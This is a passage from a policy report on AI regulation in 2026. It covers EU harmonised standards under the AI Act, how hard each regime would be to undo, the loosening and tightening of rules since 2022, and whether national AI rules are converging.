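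The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 dates from 2023, so Europe could in principle have adopted it for the Act's quality management duty. JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, from the Commission's own research centre, explains what was wrong with existing international work in this field:

- It mostly protects the objectives of the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.
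- It looks at how an organisation runs itself, while the Act also needs standards that look at each product from design to use.
- Some of it is only guidance, and a standard has to contain clear, checkable requirements to give a presumption of conformity.

Suppose a company's software wrongly rejects 1% of job applicants. The company may lose very little, because it has plenty of other candidates, so a risk management system built around the company's own objectives could treat this as an acceptable risk. The AI Act requires the company to consider what happens to the people it rejected.

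The JRC is part of the European Commission, which requested the new standard, but the draft supports the JRC's argument. CEN-CENELEC says in its draft of EN 18286 that "quality" can be understood as compliance with the AI Act's requirements for providers. This makes the standard useful in Europe but awkward as a global model, because another country would have to replace this central concept or adopt European law with it.

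Even so, the law firm CMS expects most organisations to adapt their existing systems rather than rebuild them, because annexes match the draft's clauses to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard.

### Where the drafts stand

By July 2026 JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authorities. But many of the published ones are reports or cover subjects outside the Commission's request. Only EN 18286, on quality management, has gained legal effect as a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

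In May CEN-CENELEC opened public enquiries on three other drafts: *AI Risk Management* (2026), *prEN 18282* on cybersecurity, and *prEN 18229-1* on logging (the automatic recording of what a system does).

| Standard | Subject | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | In legal effect since 14 October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, sent to enquiry in May |
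| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, with publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, with publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18283 and 18284 | Bias and the quality of datasets | Drafts |

The remaining timetable is tight. EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to legal effect, judging by Digital Policy Alert's dates. If the logging standard appears at the end of May 2027 and takes as long, it will become a harmonised standard around September, about three months before the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply on 2 December. Many companies will have to start with drafts, which may differ from the final text.

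Unfinished choices could last a long time, although CEN-CENELEC says that if a standard skipped the formal vote, JTC 21 will start revising it immediately after publication. Changing a test or a form will be easier than changing how companies have organised their staff.

The EU has no harmonised standard for frontier models, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. The Commission instead points developers to the Code of Practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity. Developers therefore have less legal certainty than a harmonised standard would give them, but the EU has less to undo if it changes its approach.

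### Scoring the regimes for lock-in

The table below scores AI rules on the five conditions that made QWERTY hard to replace, with British wall sockets for comparison. A score of 0 means that a condition is mostly absent in December 2026, 1 that it is partly present, and 2 that it is strong. The scores are rough judgements, and the conditions do not have equal weight.

| | Durable installed base | Complementary parts | Many uncoordinated users | No gateway | Slow replacement | Total |
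|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU, high-risk systems** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | **7** |
| **China** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | **6** |
| **South Korea** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **4** |
| **EU, frontier models** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **3** |
| **California and New York** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| **Japan and the UK** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| **British wall sockets** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | **9** |

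The EU's rules for high-risk systems rank as the hardest to undo because they cover companies in many industries and are tied to standards, assessors and older product safety laws. Few companies have adapted to them so far, since the main duties haven't begun, but the number will probably grow quickly as December 2027 approaches.

China's score does not show that the government could easily change its AI rules but has a strong political reason not to. The Cyberspace Administration can change the rules for every provider on the same day, as Sweden's government did when it moved traffic to the other side of the road. But the AI content rules are part of a much larger censorship system, and no foreign test report can replace Chinese approval.

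The rules for frontier models in both the EU and the American states would be relatively easy to undo, mainly because there are few developers and each can use one safety file for several governments. South Korea's law covers more companies because it also sets duties for high-impact uses, but its ministry hasn't begun imposing fines.

### Which parts are hard to replace

Rules that affect only the models themselves would be easy to change, since developers soon replace models anyway. Tests are also easy to change, because researchers already replace a test when models get too good at it.

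Computation thresholds are also easy to rewrite, at least on paper. The Commission can adjust the EU's figure without a new act of the Parliament and Council. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to pass them. The greater danger is that a threshold will stay the same while its effect changes. If developers learn to build equally capable models with a tenth of the computation, a model that once needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations will need only 2 × 10²⁵, and will fall outside California's law, though not the EU's heavier duties.

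Legal categories are harder to replace because other documents rely on them. The AI Act's idea of a "high-risk" system appears in its standards, and companies will use it in contracts, insurance policies and staff manuals. If legislators redrew the category, all of those texts would need checking. Legislators can add or remove uses from the list fairly easily, but replacing the classification of systems by their use would be a much larger change.

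ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for the certification bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors who have invested in training and accreditation for this work have a reason to defend the standard, as the makers of compulsory safety devices do.

Compliance departments may last longest. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Once a company has created these jobs, the people in them will probably stay through many generations of models.

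But only some of what these people know is tied to one country. Knowing how to test whether a model helps with cyberattacks will be useful under almost any law, while expertise in the AI Act's conformity documents would lose much of its value if the system changed. Governments can make it easier to switch systems later by writing rules that rely on the first kind of knowledge where possible.

### Will institutions outlast the models?

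There is a strong case that AI rules will not become locked in. Changing them does not require rebuilding physical infrastructure. Compliance consists largely of tests and documents, and language models can help convert a file from one regulator's format to another's. Most of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have few binding rules to abandon. The EU has already used *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to postpone its main duties for high-risk AI systems before they took effect.

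Frontier AI rules in different places also involve some of the same people. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported an unsuccessful California bill and then chaired a working group for the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, helped write both California's expert report on frontier AI and the EU code. The same few developers lobby in each place. CSIS argues that this shared work explains the similarities between the rules better than the idea that Europe exported its own. Plug makers had no comparable group working in many countries before national designs spread.

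Institutions outlast the technology they regulate. Four in five of the governing bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI. Governments have assigned AI regulation to institutions they already had. The EU built on product safety law, New York used its financial regulator, and China used its internet regulator. Each institution brings its own forms, staff and ideas about harm. Part of the installed base of rules and institutions is therefore older than AI, and a new model does not replace it.

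The AI Act has added an advisory forum, a board of member states and a scientific panel to the existing institutions, and the forum elected its co-chairs in November 2026 for two-year terms, according to Uuk. These bodies could push for reform, but their role will depend on the Act.

This reply makes a stronger case that national differences will last than that they will be expensive. A frontier developer can send similar evidence to a product safety office in Brussels and an emergency office in California for decades without much waste. It will need more legal work, but not a separate model for each jurisdiction.

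High-risk systems are different because more companies supply them, and those companies are often much smaller. Each will need a management system, technical documents and, in some cases, an outside assessor. The EU could bring its definitions or test methods closer to international ones at unusually low cost before December 2027, while only one of its standards has legal effect and most companies have yet to build around the rest. Britain had a similar opportunity in 1944, when it chose a new electrical socket before building a million houses.

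## Whether AI safety rules have only tightened

AI rules have not only tightened. The US government and the state of Colorado have loosened theirs, and the EU has postponed duties that it had already written into law, so it still has time to bring its high-risk rules closer to international ones. It is harder to judge whether loosening is rare, because most governments have not yet revised their first AI laws.

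### Seventeen changes since 2022

The table below compares each change with the law as it stood just before, including laws that had passed but not yet started to apply. It leaves out failed bills because a weak law could otherwise look like a retreat from a stronger bill, even where there had been no law before. The last three columns correspond to the three meanings of "ratchet".

| Date | Change | Requirements | Scope | Number of rules |
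|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | China's rules on recommendation algorithms take effect | Stricter | Wider | More |
| January 2023 | China's rules on synthetic images, sound and text take effect | Stricter | Wider | More |
| August 2023 | China's rules for public generative AI services take effect | Stricter | Wider | More |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report to the US government | Stricter | Wider | More |
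| May 2024 | Colorado passes its AI Act | Stricter | Wider | More |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act | Stricter | Wider | More |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | Looser | Narrower | Fewer |
| August 2025 | Colorado postpones its Act | Looser | Same | Same |
| September 2025 | China's detailed labelling rules take effect | Stricter | Wider | More |
| September 2025 | California passes SB 53 | Stricter | Wider | More |
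| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Stricter | Wider | More |
| January 2026 | South Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect, with no fines for at least a year | Stricter | Wider | More |
| May 2026 | Colorado replaces its Act | Mixed | Mixed | Same |
| June 2026 | The US government bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | Stricter | Wider | More |
| By June 2026 | Illinois approves SB 315, on frontier models | Stricter | Wider | More |
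| July 2026 | The EU amends the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| October 2026 | Connecticut's CART Act begins to apply | Stricter | Wider | More |

Thirteen of these changes made the rules stricter, two made them looser and two were mixed. The list is a selection, so the exact proportions mean little. Most of the thirteen were also a government's first rules on their subject, so they could not have loosened existing ones.

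The five cases in which a government revisited its existing rules are more informative. They are the revocation of Biden's order, Colorado's two changes, the EU's Omnibus and China's labelling rules, which built on a duty from 2023. Only the labelling rules were plainly stricter.

### Three versions of the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated AI mainly by use and had no specific duties for general-purpose models. The member states' governments added some in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT appeared, and the European Parliament proposed its own in June 2023. Both were responding to technology that had changed while they were still working on the law, not to an accident.

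| | Proposal, 2021 | AI Act, 2024 | After the Omnibus, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banned practices** | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| **General-purpose models** | No specific duties | Duties for all, heavier ones for the most capable | The same duties |
| **Systems with only a minor role in a high-risk field** | High-risk | Exempt, but the provider must register them | Exempt, with less to register |
| **Staff knowledge of AI** | No duty | Companies must take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support its development |
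| **Start of the main high-risk duties** | Two years after the law enters into force | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **Highest fine** | €30 million or 6% of turnover | €35 million or 7% of turnover | The same |

The Act became stricter in most respects between 2021 and 2024, but the exemption for systems with a minor role loosened it. For example, software that only sorts job applications into folders could be exempt from the high-risk duties even though hiring is on the high-risk list.

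The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk duties would have started. It delayed the duties for standalone systems, such as hiring software, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices by 12 months to 2 August 2028. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's guide, also lists 2030 as a new deadline for systems that public authorities use, but the 2024 Act already contained that date.

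The Omnibus made several permanent changes as well, according to the European Union's official text:

- Fines for most violations by "small mid-caps", companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized, now have a lower ceiling. A company with €100 million in revenue that broke the high-risk rules could previously have faced a fine of up to €15 million. The maximum is now 3% of its revenue, or €3 million.
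- All small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified quality management system. Previously only the very smallest could.
- AI in machinery now comes mainly under machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent safety requirements by August 2028.
- An AI feature that only helps the user or improves performance no longer counts as a "safety component", unless its failure would endanger people or property.

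The rule on staff knowledge of AI had applied since February 2025, so this loosened a duty already in force. The final law loosened the rules less than the Commission had proposed. The Commission had wanted to remove the duty from companies altogether. It had also proposed abolishing registration for the exempt systems, but Parliament and the member states rejected that.

### The ban on "nudifier" apps

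The Omnibus also banned AI that makes realistic intimate or sexual images, video or sound of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

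A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant to make such material. It also breaks the ban if the system can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the material and lacks adequate safeguards, such as filters or training to refuse these requests. An ordinary image generator can therefore stay on the market if its provider takes reasonable precautions. A business that uses AI breaks the ban only if it sets out to make the prohibited material. The ban also covers systems that were already on sale.

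The Omnibus strengthened enforcement too. The Commission's AI Office now has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group develops both. It can inspect those companies and fine them up to 5% of their average daily turnover for each day they fail to comply with certain orders.

### How much did missing standards matter?

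The law's stated reason for the delay is that standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, which would have made compliance more expensive than expected. The standards were certainly late, since no harmonised standard for high-risk AI had legal effect when the duties were due to start in August 2026.

Caroli, who worked on the AI Act on Parliament's side of the negotiations, disputes in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* (2025) that standards were the main problem. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the law could have applied without any. But it couldn't have worked without national authorities to enforce it, and many member states hadn't finished setting those up. By this account, governments were giving both themselves and companies extra time.

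This is a good legal point, though a firm with 20 employees would have struggled to prove compliance without a standard.

Under the Commission's first draft, the duties for standalone systems would have started six months after the Commission declared the standards and other support ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. Caroli noticed that this gave companies, whose employees sit on the committees that write the standards, a reason to delay them. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a press release from March 2026, reports that members voted 569 to 45 for fixed dates instead. The final law also sets fixed dates, so a late standard no longer automatically delays a duty, though companies can still hope that legislators will postpone the duties again.

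The lack of standards explains the postponement reasonably well, but not the lower fines for mid-sized companies or the reduced training requirements for staff. Those changes came from a wider campaign to reduce the burden of EU regulation.

### A pause or a rollback?

Even the two members who steered the Omnibus through Parliament described it differently. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, said "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act". Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, said the Omnibus extended some timelines while "preserving the AI Act's architecture", as the European Parliament reported. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that McNamara's group and several on the right thought the changes did not go far enough. The Greens and the Left saw no need to reopen the Act and said the EU had "yielded to blackmail",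 but they welcomed the nudifier ban.

*The AI Omnibus*, by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the law did loosen the rules. People will wait longer for protection from systems that already affect them in workplaces, schools and policing. The public register will contain less information about systems that companies have classified as low-risk. AlgorithmWatch also fears the precedent, because powerful companies can now "treat implementation as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike".

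Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) makes the opposite criticism of the Omnibus, that it hardly changed the Act. On this view, the Act's real faults are in its design. For instance, one set of standards has to suit both hospitals and police forces, and there are too few of the assessors the Act relies on. A company that cannot comply today because it has no suitable standard may still be unable to comply when the new deadline arrives.

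Most of the high-risk duties are intact on paper, but the delay has a permanent effect that neither Kokalari's "pause" nor McNamara's "timelines" describes. The AI Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the start date only if their design later changes significantly, so delaying that date exempts more systems.

Under the 2024 timetable, a company launching a hiring tool in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first day. Under the new one, it can keep selling the tool after December 2027 without ever complying, as long as it leaves the design essentially unchanged. A competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to meet all the requirements. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in August 2030.

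This is grandfathering, as with the three-wire electric ranges. It will probably matter less for AI, because companies change their software far more often than people rewire their kitchens. But it gives a company a reason to avoid improving an old product, since a large improvement could bring the product under the law.

The Omnibus therefore combined a modest loosening with a longer postponement and one significant new ban. In December 2026, a company selling AI in Europe has more rules to follow than it had a year earlier, but fewer than it would have had by now under the original 2024 Act.

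### The American order that disappeared in a day

On 30 October 2023 President Biden ordered companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the federal government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results. The order did not require the models to meet any particular level of safety. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

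Some of what had developed around the order survived. The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up within NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but continued to test models by agreement with developers. By June 2026 it had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS. Higgs described the same incomplete retreat after wars, but the testing that remains here is voluntary.

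### California's second attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which also covers only the largest models, so that limit can't have been his only objection to SB 1047.

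| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Who has duties** | Developers, suppliers of computing power and auditors | Developers |
| **Written safety framework** | Required | Required |
| **Ability to shut the model down completely** | Required | Not required |
| **Outside audit** | Every year | Optional, but the developer must say whether it used outside evaluators |
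| **Reporting a safety incident** | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| **Largest penalty** | A percentage of the cost of the computing power used for training | $1 million per violation |

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process in a single year. An early version required outside audits, but the signed law does not. Governor Kathy Hochul also negotiated the maximum fines down from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

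CSIS finds that the strictest state bills have failed and that the successful ones mostly require what leading companies already do. Illinois's SB 315 is a partial exception because it makes outside evaluation compulsory, a requirement that California and New York both considered and dropped. If the requirement works without much trouble, other states may well copy it, in which case the rules will have tightened after an early compromise. That would be consistent with a ratchet, but also with legislators learning from one another.

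### Colorado replaces a law before it starts

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was the first broad American state law on the use of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". The legislature postponed the start of these duties from February to the end of June 2026, then repealed the Act on 14 May, before any of them took effect.

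The replacement, SB 26-189, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world results. That may be a sensible change of method. But Colorado also gave businesses almost a year beyond the original date and dropped the rule that supporters considered a landmark, so "refinement" understates how much the state has loosened its requirements.

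Even the replacement may start late in practice. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the original law in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reports that enforcement of the replacement was suspended in October while officials were still writing its detailed rules.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Since 2025 federal politicians have repeatedly tried to stop states from regulating AI:

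| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a large budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order creating a task force to sue states and threatening some of their federal funding | State laws remained in force |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations for a light national law that would override state ones | Congress would have to pass it |
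| June 2026 | A bipartisan House draft that would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | House Democrats objected within hours |
| July 2026 | A federal proposal directed at state AI laws on ideological grounds | Opponents contested it |

The July proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

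A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Congress can override state laws, and federal agencies can sometimes do so if Congress has given them the power. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center had contested every federal move since December 2025. At the end of November 2026 the argument was still about what the president and agencies could do, which suggests that Congress had not passed an override.

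CT Mirror's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI more, six months after Trump had warned them not to. A new Connecticut law has required employers since October to say in layoff notices whether AI was involved.

A federal override of state laws would not necessarily loosen the rules overall. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the June draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The draft would also have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). California and New York require no audits, so for the largest developers the draft would have been stricter than either state's law in one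 important respect, though it would have barred states from adding rules of their own for three years.

### China softens a draft

China's Cyberspace Administration published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The final version, which it issued with six other government bodies in July, was noticeably milder:

| | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisations that don't serve the public** | No clear exemption | Exempt |
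| **Accuracy of output** | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy |
| **Training data** | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must work to make it more so |
| **After a model produces banned content** | Retrain it within three months so that it doesn't happen again | Act promptly and retrain the model, with no fixed deadline |
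| **Fines** | Up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Whatever other laws provide |
| **Political content** | Must reflect "core socialist values" | The same |

No company could have guaranteed that a language model's output would always be true, so parts of the draft would have amounted to a ban. The officials relaxed the requirements where compliance was technically impossible or very expensive, but kept the political requirement. This resembles the wiring code's exemption for welders, whose equipment could not work with the safety device. The final rules were still stricter than what China had before, and the labelling rules of 2025 added to them.

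The government has been less eager to pass a general AI law. Its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed one, but its 2025 plan did not.

Canada also shelved a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The government introduced it in June 2022, and it died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. South Korea passed a law but chose to begin with at least a year without fines. Like Colorado's postponement, this grace period will end unless the government acts again.

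### Why some rules loosened and others did not

The legal form of a rule seems to affect how quickly and completely a government can loosen it more than whether the government will try. Trump ended Biden's order with a signature, while the EU needed 250 days to get the Omnibus from proposal into force, and most of the AI Act survived. But a statute doesn't guarantee that a rule will last, since Colorado repealed its Act three days before the second anniversary of its signing.

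Competition is the reason politicians mention most. Kokalari wanted Europe to become "an AI continent", and the Trump administration wants to stay ahead of China. But fear of losing companies can't be decisive by itself, because California, home to most of the leading American developers, passed SB 53 anyway. That fear may limit how strict a new law can be, as the veto of SB 1047 suggests, without preventing the law altogether.

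Cost explains more of the pattern, particularly who bears it. The rules that legislators postponed in Europe and Colorado covered thousands of ordinary businesses that make or use AI for hiring, lending and similar decisions. The EU barely changed its duties for general-purpose models, although they apply to some of the most powerful companies in the world. A developer that spends billions of dollars on computing power can afford a safety report, while a small software firm may need to hire its first compliance officer. Biden's order is the main exception. It applied to only a few developers and cost them little, but it ended because the other party won an election.

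Apart from Biden's order and the EU's duty on staff knowledge, the rules that governments loosened had not yet started to apply. Repeal at that stage saves companies the whole cost of complying, and hardly anyone has invested enough in the rule to defend it. The Omnibus is good evidence that the EU can loosen an AI law before it applies, but much weaker evidence that it could loosen one in 2030, when companies will have been complying for years.

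### Did the incidents of 2026 lead to binding rules?

None of the changes in the record followed an accident that killed many people. Without one, governments had less reason to resist complaints about cost, which may be part of why they found it fairly easy to loosen rules in 2025 and 2026.

Two smaller shocks did produce binding measures. Brussels Signal's *European Parliament backs ban on AI sexual abuse images* (2026) reports that the nudifier ban followed public anger over sexualised deepfakes. Much of the anger concerned Grok, xAI's chatbot, which people had used to undress women and children in photographs. The Commission's November 2025 proposal contained no such ban, but Parliament had added one by March, and it applied by December.

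That was unusually fast for the EU, partly because legislators already had the AI Act open for amendment. AlgorithmWatch objects that legislators could have used the Act's regular procedure for reviewing its list of banned practices. If that review would have led to the same ban a year or two later, the scandal mainly made the ban come sooner. The ban would count as a ratchet in Higgs's sense only if it would never have passed otherwise.

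The other shock was the abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model that could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Anthropic restricted its release in April 2026. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said that the White House was considering an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The order that Trump issued in June only set up a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access. The export control directive of 12 June was binding, but it limited who could use Mythos and Fable and did not require Anthropic to make either safer.

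The deepfakes had identifiable victims, and hardly anyone would publicly defend the apps that made them. A ban also cost most companies little. Compulsory testing before release would have delayed the most valuable products of several large American companies to prevent harm that had not yet happened.

Where a law already exists, an incident may lead to enforcement rather than a new rule. When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in the autumn of 2026, it relied on duties that have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025 and on enforcement powers it gained a year later.

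## What could bring national AI rules together

OpenAI and Anthropic sell much the same models in Europe, California and Japan, so what they tell the European Commission about a safety incident would often be useful to other regulators. Whether those regulators can use it depends on how closely their rules match. Some countries share only terms, such as a definition of a serious incident. They could also share tests, so that a result from London means the same thing in Tokyo, or duties, so that a developer must do the same things in both places. Companies, standards committees, regulators and diplomats are pushing national AI rules closer together, but so far they have agreed more on terms than on duties.

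### The Brussels effect

EU rules sometimes change what companies and governments do outside the EU. The law professor Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) applies the idea to the draft AI Act and distinguishes two forms: a de facto effect, in which companies choose to sell EU-compliant products in other countries, and a de jure effect, in which other governments pass similar laws.

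They expected the de facto form to depend on five conditions:

1. The EU market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
2. EU rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects, since otherwise there would be nothing to spread.
3. The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the means to enforce them.
4. Customers keep buying when compliance makes a product slightly more expensive or less capable.
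5. Keeping a separate version for other markets costs more than selling the EU version everywhere.

The fifth condition is the least certain for AI. Suppose that a company earns €10 million a year in the EU and €40 million elsewhere before the EU regulates its product. It can then sell one compliant product everywhere, keep a second version for other markets, or leave the EU. These invented figures are in millions of euros a year:

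| | Cost of complying in the EU | Cost of applying the rules elsewhere too | Cost of keeping a second version | Profit with one version | Profit with two versions | Profit after leaving the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety training inside the model** | 2 | 1 | 3 | **47** | 45 | 40 |
| **Documents for regulators** | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 47 | **47.8** | 40 |
| **Very expensive rules** | 12 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 35 | **40** |

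Only the EU's safety training requirements affect customers elsewhere. Documents required by the EU are easy to leave out in other markets, so a company writes them only for Europe. If the rules are very expensive to follow, the company leaves the European market, and nothing changes for its other customers.

Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. They thought it less likely for credit scoring and many government uses, where markets are more regional. Nobody can check these forecasts properly yet, because the main high-risk duties don't start until December 2027.

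There is more evidence on frontier models, and it is mixed. The leading developers each have one safety framework for the whole company, which supports the idea that safety measures are hard to vary by market. But Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The EU's Code of Practice came out in July 2025, so it can't have caused them. A better test would be whether companies now do something worldwide that only the EU asks for, such as assessing whether a model could manipulate people on a large scale.

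Companies have also resisted the code within Europe. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both still have to obey the AI Act.

Some products reach Europe late, and Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) points to the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, as a cause. The GDPR is also the standard example of a successful Brussels effect, so the same law can spread abroad and delay products at home. Launching late is like leaving the market temporarily, and suggests that companies don't design everything for Europe first.

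### Do other governments copy the AI Act?

Siegmann and Anderljung described four ways in which EU law could spread to other governments. A government may admire the law and use it as a blueprint, or encounter its ideas in international negotiations. Its exporters may already comply with the EU law, so a similar law at home would add little to their costs. The EU can also make similar rules a condition of trade.

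So far, few countries have closely imitated the AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* singles out Peru as an enthusiast and otherwise finds only Canada and Brazil drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill has since died. Counting close imitators may understate the EU's influence, because a government can borrow a definition or a duty without copying the whole law. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal concept of "general-purpose AI" to the AI Act. They also report that Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties for AI providers among the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

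The 2022 forecast was also that China was more likely than the United States to adopt EU-style rules. For frontier models, this looks wrong when US state laws are counted, because California's law is much closer to the EU code than China's content rules are. But shared experts and company practice probably explain much of that similarity, so it isn't strong evidence of a Brussels effect either.

Almada argues in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* that the Act is hard to copy because it relies on institutions specific to the EU and reflects political compromises made there. A country that copied the presumption of conformity, for example, would also need a body like CEN-CENELEC to write the standards, an authority to check them against the law and a supply of qualified assessors. Copying the list of banned practices would be far easier.

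### International standards

A government can adopt an international standard without appearing to defer to the EU. The joint AI committee of ISO and the IEC has issued dozens of documents since it began work in 2017. According to *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), most of them concern management, basic concepts and terminology.

Such standards help people use the same terms. CEN and CENELEC, for example, have adopted ISO/IEC 22989, which defines AI terms, as a European standard. But these standards settle fewer questions about how safe a system has to be. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) distinguishes standards for procedures from standards for results. A procedural standard might require a company to assess bias, while a results standard would set the largest acceptable gap between groups. Schiff analysed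 more than 500 AI standards and notes that the ISO/IEC documents on bias and robustness often set no numerical limits. Two companies could therefore follow the same document and accept very different levels of risk.

Many AI standards cover the same ground, so companies have to choose among them or do similar work several times. Having many standards isn't necessarily a problem. Schiff cites a study that found over 250 technical standards involved in a single laptop, but few laptop owners have ever had to think about them, and they mostly cover different parts of the machine.

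### What trade law adds

Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards that exist or are nearly complete. If a regulation follows the standard and serves a legitimate aim, such as safety, the WTO presumes that it isn't an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

The article has a large exception, which lets a government depart from a standard that would be an "ineffective or inappropriate" means of achieving its legitimate aim. The agreement lists climate, geography and technological problems only as examples of possible reasons.

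The rule has had some force. An EU regulation once reserved the name "sardines" on tins for one species found mainly around Europe. An international food standard let sellers use the name for other species if they added a qualifier, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported one of those species, complained to the WTO, whose Appellate Body decided in 2002 that the EU should have based its regulation on the international standard.

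A similar complaint against the AI Act would be harder to win. The agreement covers goods, so a chatbot that customers use over the internet may fall outside it. The EU could also argue that ISO/IEC 42001 is inappropriate because it mainly protects the organisation using AI, and after the sardine case the complaining government would have to prove otherwise. Even a government that won might get nothing, because the losing government can often block a ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which stopped hearing cases in December 2019 for lack of members.

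Trade law therefore gives governments a reason to consult international standards and a way to defend laws that follow them. It is unlikely to force the EU or China to abandon AI rules they consider important.

### The dispute over private standards

Mueller and Yoo want governments to rely more on voluntary standards from private bodies than on laws like the AI Act. They claim only that this is the best of the realistic alternatives. They argue that engineers who work with the technology know more about it than legislators do, that competing standards let users choose what works, and that a private standard can be used in other countries without a treaty.

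Their main precedent is the internet. In the late 1980s many governments backed a set of network standards that ISO had planned in detail before anyone had much experience using them. A rival group, the Internet Engineering Task Force, preferred to approve methods that already worked on real networks. Its standards won, and the internet still runs on them.

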